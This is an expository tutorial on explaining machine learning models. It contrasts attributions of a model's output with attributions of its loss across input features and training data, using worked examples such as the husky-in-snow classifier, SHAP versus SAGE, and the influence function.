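# Explaining why a model succeeds versus explaining what it computes

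## Outputs, losses and what an attribution explains

In machine learning, an *attribution* is a set of scores that divides a number among the parts of a system. The parts may be pieces of a model, its training examples, or features of its input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a prompt. Researchers compute attributions to find out why a model behaves as it does. They first choose the number to divide, called the *target quantity*. An *output attribution* divides something the model produces, such as its score for a particular answer, whether or not that answer is right. A *loss attribution* divides a measure of how well the model did, so it also depends on the right answer.

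Explanations of a model's output and of its loss can disagree about a single photograph. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, describes a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "Wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the frame, whatever the animal's colour or pose. It therefore classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

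The snow produced the classifier's answer, "Wolf". We can't ask what made the classifier succeed on this photograph, because it failed, but we can ask how the snow affected its performance, and here the snow did harm. In a photograph of a wolf in snow, the same white patch also pushes the classifier towards "Wolf", but there it helps. The output attribution therefore has the same sign in both photographs, while the loss attribution changes sign.

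The experimenters deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them right, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students had also seen LIME's explanations of those predictions, only 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned the snowy background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. LIME explains outputs, so the students had to judge for themselves that snow is a poor reason to call something a wolf.

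### Models, losses and ablation

A *model* is a function $f$ that turns an *input* $x$ into an output. A classifier first produces a list of *logits*, one raw score for each possible answer. The softmax function turns logits into *probabilities* by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The *label* $y$ is the answer recorded as correct for $x$.

A *loss* $\ell$ compares the output with the label, and lower is better. Classifiers usually use *cross-entropy loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Models that predict a quantity, such as how long an operation will take, often use *squared error*, the square of the difference between the prediction and the true value. *Accuracy* is a cruder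 measure, the share of inputs for which the top-scoring answer matches the label. Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss on examples from a *training distribution*, the population of inputs that those examples represent. The *test distribution* is the population on which the model is later evaluated, and it may differ greatly from the training distribution.

Researchers often find out what a part contributes by *ablation*, which means replacing the part's value with zero, an average or the value from another input, so that it no longer carries information about the case at hand. Suppose the classifier gives the husky photograph a logit of 2 for "Wolf" and 0 for "Husky", which makes the probability of "Wolf" 0.88. Painting the snow grey brings both logits to 0 and the probability to 0.5, so the snow's output attribution is +2 logits. Cross-entropy against the label "Husky" is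 2.13 with the snow and 0.69 without it, so the snow adds about 1.4 to the loss. If a photograph of a wolf in snow gets the same logits, the loss is 0.13 with the snow and 0.69 without it, so the snow lowers the loss by nearly 0.6.

Ablating one part at a time goes wrong when two parts duplicate each other, because removing either one changes nothing. Many methods therefore use the *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory that gives each part its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the parts could be added:

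$$\phi_i(u)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ parts, and $u(S)$ is the target quantity when only the parts in $S$ are present. The scores add up to $u(D)-u(\emptyset)$, the difference between the target with all parts present and with none. Shapley values use the same formula to divide up the target whether $u$ is a logit or a loss.

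The parts can be input features, training examples or model components. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) use one notation for all three kinds of attribution and argue that the fields studying them share their main techniques. They define every score as a share of the output $f(x)$. But they describe the leave-one-out score, which comes from retraining the model without one training example, as a difference in performance. The slip is easy to make because the technique looks the same whether it is applied to the output or to performance.

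A component can be a neuron, a layer or a *circuit*, meaning a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers credit with carrying out a task. Circuits also produce wrong answers. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, the AI company Anthropic's interpretability publication, researchers described asking the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a deep learning researcher. The model named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The researchers found that internal features representing familiar names and known answers were active and suppressed other features that normally lead the model to say it cannot answer. When they inhibited the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. They did not need a correct title to trace this process.

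### Three kinds of target quantity

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, brought 26 explanation methods into a single framework. Each method removes input features and watches what happens, and each makes three independent choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to watch, and how to condense the results into a summary. The choice of behaviour is the choice of target quantity. Write $F(x_S)$ for the model's output on input $x$ when only the features in $S$ remain. The simplest target is the output itself:

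$$u_x(S)=F(x_S)$$

Occlusion works this way. It blanks out one patch of an image at a time and records how the prediction changes. LIME and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, also explain outputs. Other methods bring in the label:

$$v_{xy}(S)=-\ell\big(F(x_S),\,y\big)$$

The minus sign is there so that informative features get positive scores. CXPlain, which removes features one at a time and measures the change in loss, belongs here. The remaining kind of target keeps the loss function but puts the full model's own output where the label was:

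$$w_x(S)=-\ell\big(F(x_S),\,F(x)\big)$$

This is a *model-matching target*. L2X ("Learning to Explain") uses it to look for a small set of features that alone lead to nearly the same prediction as the whole input, whether or not that prediction is correct.

In the invented husky example, the snow's attribution depends on the target. The snow adds 2 logits towards "Wolf" and raises the loss against the label by 1.4. For model matching, a natural loss is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Removing the snow produces an output with a KL divergence of 0.33 from the original. The figure is the same for the wolf in snow, because this loss doesn't use the label. A part that pushes towards "Wolf" is also credited in the same way as one that pushes towards "Husky", because the full model matches itself perfectly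 and removing either part can only leave the match unchanged or make it worse.

Both losses are functions of the output, so an analyst who has run the ablations for one target can reuse them for the others. However, the finished scores for one target can't be converted into scores for another. A contribution of +2 logits raised the loss by 1.4 in one photograph and lowered it by 0.6 in the other, so the +2 alone isn't enough to tell whether the contribution helped or harmed.

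Output attribution is the most common kind. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, a shorter version of the same work, tabulate 29 methods and variants. Sixteen explain the prediction, ten explain some form of loss against the label, and three use the model's own output in place of the label. Some writers define attribution as explaining the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe feature attribution as distributing credit for a single prediction, which with several classes means the logit of one class. They argue that attributions have meaning only relative to stated mathematical assumptions, and they list five choices to report, including the reference point against which a method compares the input. The choice between output and loss is not among the five because their definition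 already specifies the output. Sarpong and Commey also show that methods can disagree about the same target, citing a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The same formula can express either a loss or an output. For example, $-\log p(c \mid x)$, the negative log-probability of class $c$, is the cross-entropy loss if $c$ is the label, but an output quantity if $c is whatever class the model predicted. The two differ only on inputs that the model gets wrong.

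Attributing a language model's output involves further choices, because the model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time and takes each token back as input. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for such models have no fixed meaning until the analyst names the score, the output it belongs to, what stays fixed and which parts are eligible for credit. In one of Nguyen's examples, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The credit for "noir" goes mostly to "Le chien est", the words the model has just written, but it goes to "black" if the analyst restricts credit to the prompt.

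### One input or a whole dataset

Any of these targets can concern one input or a whole collection. For the losses, Covert and colleagues simply take the average:

$$v(S)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(X_S),Y)\big],\qquad w(S)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F(X_S),F(X))\big]$$

The permutation test, which shuffles one feature across a dataset and measures how much performance drops, uses $v$, while the Shapley Effects method uses $w$. When explaining outputs, analysts commonly compute scores for each input and then average the scores' absolute values.

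Shapley values are additive, so the average of the single-input loss attributions is exactly the attribution of the average loss. This is how the dataset-wide method SAGE relates to its single-input counterpart. However, the single-input attributions can't be recovered from their average. Suppose that 28 in every 100 snowy photographs showed huskies. With the numbers used above, snow would increase the total loss on the huskies by almost exactly as much as it reduced the total loss on the wolves. Its average loss attribution would then be about zero, an effect called *cancellation*. An analyst who saw only the average might conclude that the classifier doesn't use snow, even though snow moves every one of those predictions by two logits.

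Averaging sizes avoids cancellation but blends how large an effect is with how often it occurs. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) shows this problem in a model of mortality risk fitted to 14,407 people. In the usual bar chart of average sizes, a medical measurement that is rarely abnormal looks unimportant. A plot with one dot per person showed that many measurements had long tails, contributing little for most people and a great deal for a few.

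Totals over features can also hide problems with individual features. Lundberg and colleagues took a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take and deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but when they divided the loss among the features and tracked the score for one of the swapped rooms over time, they could clearly see where the swap began.

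### Success by a chosen standard

An output attribution requires a model and an input, and a loss attribution also requires someone to define success by specifying a label, a metric and a distribution.

Changing the test distribution can by itself change which of two classifiers is more accurate. *Why Should I Trust You?* also compared two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. One was trained on the original newsgroup posts, and the other on a cleaned version from which the experimenters had removed many features that would not carry over to other texts (author names and message headers were a known problem in this dataset). The original classifier was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts, at 94.0% to 88.6%, but less accurate on a new collection of web pages, at 57.3% to 69.0%, although neither classifier had changed. A cue such as an author's name can therefore account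 for success on the posts but not on the web pages, even though the model computes with it in the same way.

Researchers can also shape a test distribution by deliberately selecting examples. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected ordinary photographs of 200 kinds of object and removed those that a standard image classifier got right. Another classifier, DenseNet-121, scored about 2% on the remaining photographs, whereas ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on the usual photographs of the same classes. A companion set contains images of things outside the classifier's list of possible answers, chosen because a classifier confidently put them in one of its classes. Cross-entropy against the label is undefined for these images because no available answer is right, so Hendrycks and colleagues measured how well low confidence identifies them. We can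 still ask what produced the classifier's confident answers.

The attribution also depends on the metric. A part that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers cross-entropy by about 0.4 but doesn't change accuracy, because the model was already right.

Free-running text may have no label until somebody makes one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied failures by language models. In one, a small model was told to write an itinerary without commas and wrote a comma. They explained the gap between the logit of the comma and the logit of " and", which would have kept to the rule. (A gap of 1 makes the comma $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely as " and".) To find such pairs, they had four language models propose the first wrong token and people check the proposals, and they accepted an alternative only if it put the text back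 on a correct course. About a fifth of 265 failures at following instructions yielded a usable pair. The *logit difference* is an odd case because both logits are outputs, but choosing which two to compare took a judgement about the right answer.

| Target quantity | Question it answers | Needs a label? |
|---|---|---|
| The output (a logit, a probability, a predicted number) | What pushed the model towards this answer? | No, except to choose the answers in a logit difference |
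| The loss against the label | What made the answer better or worse? | Yes |
| The loss against the model's own output | Which parts are enough to reproduce what the full model does? | No |

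## Input features: what moves the prediction and what makes it right

Several widely used methods score the features of an input, and they differ in whether they divide the prediction or the loss. A small invented example shows how far apart the results can be. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent features, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with even odds. The right answer is $Y=X_1$, but the model has picked up an irrelevant second term:

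$$f(X)=X_1+0.5\,X_2$$

$X_2$ moves every prediction by half a unit and carries no information about the answer.

### Dividing the prediction

SHAP divides one prediction among the features. It needs a rule for what the model predicts when it has only the features in a set $S$. One common definition averages the output over the values that the missing features tend to take alongside the known ones:

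$$f_S(x_S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

When $S$ is empty, $f_S(x_S)$ is the mean prediction, $f_\varnothing$, and when $S$ contains every feature, it is $f(x)$. SHAP values are the Shapley values of $f_S(x_S)$, so they add up to the prediction minus the mean prediction. In the example, the mean prediction is 0. On the input $(1,1)$ the model predicts 1.5, and the SHAP values are 1 for $X_1$ and 0.5 for $X_2$. On $(1,-1)$ it predicts 0.5, and the values are 1 and $-0.5$.

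Over the whole dataset, the two features have mean absolute SHAP values of 1 and 0.5. Variance-based sensitivity analysis instead divides the variance of the output, and the features contribute 1 and 0.25 to a total of 1.25. $X_2$ matters by both measures, neither of which uses $Y$.

### Dividing the loss

Permutation importance, the rise in loss after shuffling one feature across the dataset, is the simplest loss attribution. In the example, the model's mean squared error is 0.25, all of it due to $X_2$. Shuffling $X_1$ raises the error to 2.25, so its importance is 2. Shuffling $X_2$ only replaces one random coin flip with another, so the error stays at 0.25 and its importance is 0. The score correctly shows that $X_2$ doesn't help the model, but it doesn't show that $X_2$ causes all of the error.

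SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) does register the harm. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, defined the value of a set of features as the loss of the mean prediction minus the loss when the model has only those features:

$$v_f(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\big]$$

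SAGE values are the Shapley values of $v_f$, and they add up to the model's total improvement over the mean prediction. The same calculation for a single example, without the expectations, gives SHAP values for the loss, or *loss SHAP*. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) proposed a variant that divides the gap between one example's loss and the average loss, with the label as a player alongside the features.

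With $d$ features there are $2^d$ possible sets, so Covert and colleagues estimate SAGE values by sampling:

1. Average the model's predictions over the dataset. This is the prediction with no features.
2. Draw one example $(x,y)$ and a random order of the features. Record the loss of the mean prediction on $y$.
3. Add the features one at a time in that order. After each addition, hold the features added so far at their values in $x$, fill in the rest several times with sampled values, and average the resulting predictions.
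4. Compute the loss of that averaged prediction. The fall in loss since the previous step is the credit for the feature just added, and a rise counts as negative credit.
5. Return to step 2 many times, and average each feature's credits.

The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of repetitions. A user can stop when the largest standard error is, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Computing loss SHAP for every example and then averaging gives the same values, but Covert and colleagues found that it took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations. The extra evaluations are used to compute precise scores for each example, even though only the average matters.

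The two-feature example has only two possible orders, so nothing needs sampling. The table follows the squared error as the features arrive.

| Input | First feature added | Loss with none, one, both | Credit to $X_1$ | Credit to $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $X_1$ | 1, 0, 0.25 | +1 | −0.25 |
| $(1,1)$ | $X_2$ | 1, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | +0.75 |
| $(1,-1)$ | $X_1$ | 1, 0, 0.25 | +1 | −0.25 |
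| $(1,-1)$ | $X_2$ | 1, 2.25, 0.25 | +2 | −1.25 |

Averaging over the two orders, $X_2$ gets $+0.25$ on $(1,1)$ and $-0.75$ on $(1,-1)$, while $X_1$ gets 0.5 and 1.5. The inputs with $X_1=-1$ mirror these. The SAGE values are therefore 1 for $X_1$ and $-0.25$ for $X_2$. The value function leads to the same place: $v_f$ is 1 for $X_1$ alone, $-0.25$ for $X_2$ alone and 0.75 for both, so the score for $X_2$ is

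$$\tfrac12\big[(-0.25-0)+(0.75-1)\big]=-0.25$$

Sensitivity analysis gave $X_2$ a score of $+0.25$, the same size with the opposite sign.

A loss SHAP score for a single example can be misleading, as the positive score on $(1,1)$ shows. When $X_2$ is added first, it happens to move the prediction from 0 to 0.5, closer to the right answer of 1. On $(1,-1)$ it moves the prediction away from the right answer and does more harm than it did good on $(1,1)$, and only the average over examples shows that $X_2$ increases the loss overall.

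### When the two attributions agree

For some models the two kinds of attribution are equal. In a supplement to the SAGE paper, Covert and colleagues compare $v_f$ with the function that sensitivity analysis divides, which is the variance in the output that the features in $S$ account for:

$$w_f(S)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\big)=\mathrm{Var}(f(X))-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_S)\big]$$

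Take SAGE with squared error and put the model's own output $f(X)$ where the label was. The loss of the mean prediction is now the variance of the output, and the loss with the features in $S$ is the variance that remains once those features are known:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-f_\varnothing)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-f_S(X_S))^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(f(X))-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_S)\big]=w_f(S)$$

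Variance-based sensitivity analysis is therefore SAGE with a model-matching target. Now bring the real label back, and suppose that the model is $f^*(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$, the conditional expectation of $Y$, which no other function of the features can beat on squared error. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
w_{f^*}(S)&=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]\mid X_S]\big)\\
&=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S]\big)\\
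&=\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_S)\big]\\
&=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f^*_\varnothing)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f^*_S(X_S))^2\big]\\
&=v_{f^*}(S)
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because averaging in two stages gives the same result as averaging once. The third splits the variance of $Y$ into the part $X_S$ explains and the part it doesn't. The fourth holds because $f^*_S(X_S)$ is the conditional expectation of $Y$ given $X_S$, so its squared error is the unexplained variance. The two functions agree on every set $S$, so their Shapley values agree too.

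*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) includes a formula that makes this result intuitive. If we use the best possible predictor for each set of features, adding a feature reduces the squared error by the average squared change in the prediction, so features that move the prediction more also improve it more.

For other models, subtracting one function from the other gives the size of the disagreement:

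$$v_f(S)-w_f(S)=2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(Y-f(X),\;f_S(X_S)\big)$$

The gap depends on whether the model's errors, $Y-f(X)$, vary together with what it predicts from the features in $S$. In the example the error is $-0.5X_2$ and the prediction from $X_2$ alone is $0.5X_2$. Their covariance is $-0.25$, so the gap is $-0.5$, which is the distance from $0.25$ to $-0.25$. (Covert and colleagues call the conditional expectation under squared error the only case of agreement. The formula allows small exceptions, such as a model that is always too high by the same amount.)

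A miscalibrated model can show a gap even when it has exactly the right information. Suppose again that $Y=X_1$, but the model predicts $2X_1$. The feature $X_1$ accounts for all of the output variance, which is 4, but its SAGE value is 0 because overshooting by 1 every time gives the same loss as always predicting the mean. If the metric were whether the prediction has the right sign, $X_1$ would raise accuracy from chance to 100%.

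For classifiers with cross-entropy loss, the best possible model outputs the true probabilities $p(y\mid x)$. Given only the features in $S$, it outputs $p(y\mid x_S)$, and its expected loss is the *conditional entropy* $H(Y\mid X_S)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains when those features are known. The value function becomes

$$v_{f^*}(S)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X_S)=I(Y;X_S)$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. The SAGE value of feature $i$ is then

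$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,I(Y;X_i\mid X_{\mathrm{before}(i)})\,\big]$$

where $\pi$ is a random order of the features and $\mathrm{before}(i)$ is the set of features that come ahead of $i$ in it. This is the average information that the feature adds to what the earlier ones have already supplied. Mutual information is never negative, and neither are the corresponding SAGE values under squared error. A SAGE value that is clearly negative therefore means that the model has learnt something wrong, at least when the analyst computes it by the definition above.

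*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that, under squared error, SAGE values converge to a property of the data as the fitted model approaches the best predictor. Scientists rely on this convergence when they use a model's attributions to learn about the world, but it gives them little assurance if the model is far from the best predictor.

### Overfitted models and corrupted data

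*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which the two kinds of score disagreed completely. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, was trained on 20 independent random features and a random target. The best possible model would have predicted the same number every time, but XGBoost overfitted the small dataset. Mean absolute SHAP showed every feature that the model used, while permutation importance on test data showed that none of them mattered. Both results were correct, because the features changed the model's predictions without making them more accurate on the test data.

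The result depends on using test data. On its own training data, a badly overfitted model nearly reproduces the labels, so $Y$ is close to $f(X)$ and, by the argument above, a loss attribution becomes an output attribution. In *PFI*, Dankers compared permutation importance on training and test data for models that predicted a class from four independent features. The score was the loss after shuffling a feature divided by the loss before, so 1 means no effect. For a well-tuned model, the scores ranged from 1 to 2.4 on test data and from 1.1 to 4 on training data. For a deliberately overfitted model, the test scores hardly changed, but the training scores covered a much wider range. The order of the four features stayed the same throughout, so an analyst who looked only at the ranking would have missed the overfitting. *Model Interpretation*, a chapter of the manual for the mlr3 machine learning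 toolkit, recommends an independent test set for methods based on performance and treats the choice as less important for methods that explain predictions.

It can be hard to tell whether a surprising output attribution reflects a fault in the method or in the model. *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023) trained a random forest, another combination of decision trees, to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and included each passenger's ID number among the features. For one passenger, the ID number had the second-largest SHAP value. Scrambling the ID numbers barely changed the spread of their scores, which is strong evidence that the numbers carry no information about survival. Loecher calls such scores biased, and they are a biased guide to what predicts survival. But the forest did use the ID number, so the score may correctly describe how the forest made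 its prediction.

Loecher's remedy compares SHAP values from a forest trained on the cases being explained with values from a forest trained on other cases. In a simulation with one informative feature out of five, the two sets of values agreed closely for that feature ($R^2$ of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) and hardly at all for the other four (0.05 or less). Loecher then shrinks a feature's scores more when its two sets of values agree less. The corrected scores also reflect whether a second forest would learn the same pattern, so they no longer describe what one particular forest computes.

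Loss attributions can also locate a fault in the data. Covert and colleagues trained a model on 36,169 records from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing campaigns, then corrupted the test set in three separate ways: moving every month forward by one, converting call length from minutes to seconds, and converting it from minutes to hours. Accuracy fell each time. The SAGE value for the month was much lower than on intact validation data, and the value for call length also revealed the change of units. The feature scores therefore helped identify the faulty column, which total accuracy can't do. An output attribution would probably be poor at detecting the shifted months, because the model still responds to the month about as strongly as before, even though the month is now wrong. Lundberg and colleagues' swapped operating rooms, described earlier, were the same kind of fault.

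Covert and colleagues also tested whether SAGE values measure predictive power in general. They drew 5,000 random subsets of features for each of four datasets, and 1,500 for MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), and trained a new model on each subset. They then correlated the models' performance with the summed importance of the features in each subset.

| Method | Bank marketing | Bike rental | Credit quality | Breast cancer | MNIST |
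|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.9937 | 0.9815 | 0.9565 | 0.8611 | 0.4868 |
| Permutation importance | 0.9918 | 0.9798 | 0.9571 | 0.8581 | 0.4855 |
| Models with one feature each | 0.9666 | 0.9587 | 0.9542 | 0.8718 | 0.4865 |
| Retraining without one feature | 0.9779 | 0.9651 | 0.2621 | −0.0371 | −0.4536 |

SAGE was best on three datasets and second on the other two, but its lead over permutation importance never exceeded 0.003. Permutation importance did nearly as well for this purpose with much less computation. On MNIST, whose 784 pixels largely duplicate one another, no method's sums tracked performance closely. The comparison is evidence about how to divide a loss, but because it left out mean absolute SHAP, it doesn't show that loss attributions predict performance better than output attributions do.

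### Credit for features the model never uses

SAGE as defined can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) made this their main objection in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*. They drew two features with a correlation of 0.6, made the answer a multiple of one of them, and fitted models to 10,000 samples, repeating this 100 times. The other feature, which was irrelevant to the answer, received a non-zero SAGE value.

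Suppose the model has learnt the rule exactly and uses only the relevant feature. If the irrelevant feature is added first, it predicts $0.6^2=36\%$ of the variance through its correlation with the relevant one. If it is added second, it contributes nothing. The definition averages over the two orders, so the irrelevant feature gets 18% of the credit and the only feature the model uses gets 82%.

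Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose as a minimal axiom that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the answer beyond what all the other features supply. SAGE violates this axiom. But scores based only on unique information can be close to zero for two features that both predict the answer well, if they are near-copies of each other, because each adds almost nothing to the other. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no feature is an exact function of the rest, and they accept that the right treatment of overlap depends on the purpose. For example, in predicting house prices, floor area and the number of rooms share much of their information. An analyst looking for what each one uniquely contributes should discount them, while one who wants useful predictors may not want to.

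The objection is strong, though, when the question is what a model computes, because the ignored feature does nothing in the model. The objection applies equally to SHAP values for a prediction. Basu describes a model that predicts lung cancer from a gene and chest pain. If the gene also makes people more likely to smoke, smoking gets a share of the prediction even though it is not an input to the model.

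The culprit in both cases is the rule for missing features. Filling them in according to the known ones is *conditional sampling*. The alternative, *marginal sampling*, draws the missing values from the data as a whole and ignores the known ones:

$$\tilde f_S(x_S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. A feature that the model ignores now always scores zero. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional sampling but used marginal sampling in their experiments, because exact conditional sampling is impractical. The objection therefore bears on the definition more than on most of the numbers that people compute. As Sarpong and Commey note, the two rules agree only when the features are independent, as they are in the two-feature example.

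Marginal sampling feeds the model combinations of feature values that never occur. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample in which $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, neither is related to $Y$, and the model is $f=X_1-X_2$. On real data the model always predicts 0, with a squared error of 1. Shuffling $X_1$ breaks the match between the copies and raises the error to 3, so a feature unrelated to $Y$ gets an importance of 2. SHAP with marginal sampling has a similar problem. If both features equal 2, it attributes an increase of 2 in the prediction to $X_1$ and a decrease of 2 to $X_2$, while conditional sampling gives both features zero. The marginal scores describe the formula correctly, but the model never behaves that way on real data.

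A fitted model can use features that have no bearing on the answer. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations in which two near-identical features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, were unrelated to the answer. A linear model with interactions explained 99.7% of the variance on test data but had still learnt $0.36x_1-0.36x_2$. Permutation importance marked both features as relevant. SAGE with marginal sampling gave negative scores to most of the model's features even though the model was nearly perfect, so a negative score from this method is not reliable evidence that a feature makes predictions worse. Conditional SAGE correctly identified the three features associated with the answer.

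Giving credit to features a model doesn't use can also be useful. Covert and colleagues describe a model that doesn't take race as an input but relies on postcode, which is correlated with race. Marginal sampling gives race a score of zero, while conditional sampling gives it some credit. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination may prefer the conditional score.

The choice of sampling rule can change a ranking considerably. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compares marginal sampling with an approximate form of conditional sampling that draws values from similar examples. Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings (1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation) was 0.80 to 0.82 on insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 on Californian house prices. The largest changes were in strongly correlated features such as latitude and longitude. The paper recommends keeping marginal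 sampling as the default and reporting both when features are strongly correlated.

Software also mostly defaults to marginal sampling. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent versions of TreeSHAP, the standard implementation for tree models, use it by default. Conditional sampling requires a second model that describes how the features depend on each other. The software package in Burk, Ewald and colleagues' *xplainfi* (2026) offers several. One assumes normal distributions, which is fast but works only for continuous features. More flexible methods based on random forests handle mixed data but require more computation. If the second model is poor, the scores will be too. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* also finds no existing package that attaches confidence intervals with established guarantees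 to conditional SAGE values.

*Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, warns that popular methods implicitly assume independent features, an assumption that real data rarely satisfy and practitioners often overlook. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for one symptom of this problem, permutation scores that are unreliable because shuffling features forces the model to extrapolate beyond its training data.

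The choice between explaining a model's output and explaining its loss is easier to handle, because researchers can compute both quickly. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of cooperation in economic games, reports both SHAP values and permutation importance on held-out data, with 30 shuffles per feature for the latter. The permutation scores show which features of a game help the model predict new results, and the SHAP values show in which direction each feature moves the prediction.

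## Training data: which examples shaped the answer and which improved it

Data attribution scores training examples instead of input features. Each score predicts how removing an example from the training set or changing its weight would change a number computed from the trained model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls the function that computes this number the *measurement function*. This function is the target quantity of a data attribution, and it can describe either the model's output or its performance.

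A training example can shape a model's answer without improving it. The husky classifier's training photographs of wolves in snow made it more likely to answer "Wolf" for any snowy photograph, which helped it recognize wolves but made it less accurate on huskies.

Each of the $N$ training examples has a weight $w_i$, which multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 includes the example and a weight of 0 leaves it out. Training turns the weights into parameters $\theta(w)$, and the measurement function turns the parameters into a number $f(\theta(w))$. Retraining shows the effect of changing a weight, but each change requires a full training run, and Shapley values require many more. Many methods therefore estimate the effect from one or a few trained models.

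### The influence function

The *influence function*, a tool from robust statistics, is the basis of most of these estimates. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, derive it by reducing an example's weight slightly and extrapolating. Suppose that training minimises the average loss $J(\theta)$ and reaches the best parameters, $\theta^*$. Now reduce the weight of example $z$ by $\varepsilon$:

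$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\Big[J(\theta)-\frac{\varepsilon}{N}\,\ell(z;\theta)\Big]$$

Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the original model, and $\varepsilon=1$ removes the example. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon))-\frac{\varepsilon}{N}\nabla\ell(z;\theta(\varepsilon))=0$$

Differentiate with respect to $\varepsilon$, set $\varepsilon=0$, and write $H$ for the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$:

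$$H\,\theta'(0)=\frac1N\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\theta'(0)=\frac1N H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$$

The chain rule turns this change in the parameters into a change in the measurement. Extending the straight line from $\varepsilon=0$ to $\varepsilon=1$ gives the estimated effect of removing $z$, and reversing the sign gives the influence of having $z$ in the training set:

$$I_f(z)=-\frac1N\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$$

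The last factor, $\nabla\ell(z;\theta^*)$, is the direction in parameter space that would raise the loss on $z$ fastest. Training on $z$ moves the parameters the opposite way, and $H^{-1}$ determines how far. A single example can move them a long way where the average loss is nearly flat, but not where it curves steeply, because moving them there would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. $\nabla f$ gives the sensitivity of the measurement to that movement and is the only factor that depends on the choice of measurement function. The training loss stays in the formula even for an output attribution, because training minimised that loss.

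A simple example is a model with one parameter that predicts the same number for every input. Trained on half the squared error, it learns the mean of its training values. If ten values average 5 and one of them is 14, the formula estimates that removing the 14 would lower the prediction by 0.9, while the actual drop is 1. Whether the lower prediction is better depends on the query (the test case under study). Including the 14 raises the prediction, which makes it less accurate if the right answer is 3 and more accurate if the right answer is 8.

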